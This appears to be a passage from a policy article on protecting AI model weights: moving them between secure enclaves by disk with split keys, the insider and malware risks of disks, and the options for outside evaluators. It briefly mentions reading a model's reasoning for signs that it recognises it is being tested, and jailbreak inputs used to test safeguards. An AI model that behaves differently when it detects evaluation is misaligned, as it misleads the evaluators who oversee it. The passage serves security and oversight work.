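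4. Only then does the first site send the key, split into two shares like a carried key. A courier brings one share and the other crosses the encrypted link.
5. A server in the second enclave decrypts the file and checks the signature before anyone loads the model. Staff then destroy the disk.

The draft requires two people to approve operations on protected weights, including one from its most thoroughly vetted group. It doesn't specify how the key should travel. A 32-byte key fits within any limit on outgoing data, so the company could send all of it over the link. But an attacker who had secretly copied the disk and recorded the link's traffic could then decrypt the model after breaking the key exchange. Splitting the key and sending one share on a courier's smart card prevents this attack.

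The server should encrypt the file before writing it to disk, rather than rely on the disk's built-in encryption. In 2018, Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel of Radboud University showed that they could read several popular self-encrypting drives without the password.

Encryption also means that losing a disk only delays the transfer, since the original stays in the first enclave. When Britain's tax authority lost two discs in the post in 2007, the personal details of 25 million people were at risk because the discs had a password but no encryption.

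The delay in carrying a model between sites by road depends more on the speed of the disk than on the drive. A hard disk that writes 250 megabytes per second needs 2.3 hours to store a 2.1-terabyte model, and the second site needs the same time to read it. With a 90-minute drive, the transfer takes a little over six hours, an average of about 760 megabits per second. A solid-state drive that handles 5 gigabytes per second needs only seven minutes at each end, for a total of less than two hours. A 400-gigabit link takes 42 seconds, but a company that moves a finished model once a month will hardly notice the difference.

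Disks can carry malware into an isolated network even when the weights on them are encrypted. Stuxnet reached Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably on USB drives. The receiving site should therefore read each disk on a simple, separate machine that accepts only a signed file of the expected kind.

Disks also give insiders a way around the outgoing limit. One 20-terabyte disk leaving the building each day carries an average of 1.9 gigabits per second, almost 2,000 times a limit of 1 megabit per second. The limit's effectiveness then depends on the search at the door and the control over who may write to a disk. On balance, disks are still safer for rare transfers, because guards can watch for one authorised disk a month. They would do so much less reliably if couriers carried dozens of disks every day to keep a training run in sync.

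### Moving the tests instead

An outside evaluator who wants to test a model often doesn't need the weights at all. Ten thousand test questions of 2,000 bytes each take up 20 megabytes, a hundred-thousandth of the size of the model. If each answer has 1,000 tokens, all the answers together can leave an enclave in about five minutes at 1 megabit per second. The evaluator and the company can choose among three arrangements:

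| Arrangement | What moves | Who can see the tests | What the evaluator can study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator receives the weights | The model, on a disk | Only the evaluator | Everything, including the model's inner workings |
| The tests go into the enclave | Questions and test programs | The company, unless it seals off part of the enclave | Everything, but only with software approved in advance |
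| The evaluator has remote access | Questions in, answers out | The company | Answers and whatever else the company releases |

Remote access creates no new copy of the weights and is enough for most tests of what a model can do. A company can also give evaluators access that its customers don't get. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given the UK's AI Security Institute versions of its models that refuse fewer requests. However, a remote evaluator has to trust that the company is running the model it says it is.

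The evaluator may also want to read the model's written reasoning to check for things such as whether it recognises that it is being tested. The draft suggests removing this text to save bandwidth. At 20,000 tokens of reasoning per question, sending it with the same ten thousand answers would take another 1.8 hours at 1 megabit per second, which is a short delay for such evidence.

Research on a model's inner workings requires direct access to the weights, so the evaluator's programs have to run inside the enclave. Under the draft, staff would have to test and sign every program first, and nobody could write code interactively in the enclave. This would slow research in which each result suggests the next experiment. Evaluators who come in person would need the company's highest vetting or a constant escort.

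The draft's screening of outside data should block inputs designed to defeat a model's safeguards, but evaluators need those inputs to test the safeguards. The company would have to exempt these tests from screening and run them in a separate part of the enclave, where a successful attack on the model could do no harm.

Classified tests are the best reason to move the weights. An agency that asks a model about nuclear weapons can't send its questions to a company site that the government hasn't approved to hold them. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify a site, but an agency is unlikely to accept that for classified material. The agency can instead run the model in its own building. A model of 2.1 terabytes fits into the memory of 11 chips with 192 gigabytes each. Running it takes a few more chips, so two or three servers may be enough.

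Nevo proposes that the US government build small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch. They would serve government users and could also take in a model found to be critical only after it was trained. These facilities would be suitable for delivery by disk, because each model needs only one disk and no fast link to the AI company.

For access that stays with the company, Nevo recommends rate limits and vetted interfaces. He reserves isolated networks for people who need the most freedom to work with the weights. Most evaluators should therefore start with remote access and move into the enclave only for work that requires it. The company can close a remote account when the tests end, but it can't check whether an agency has deleted every copy of a file.
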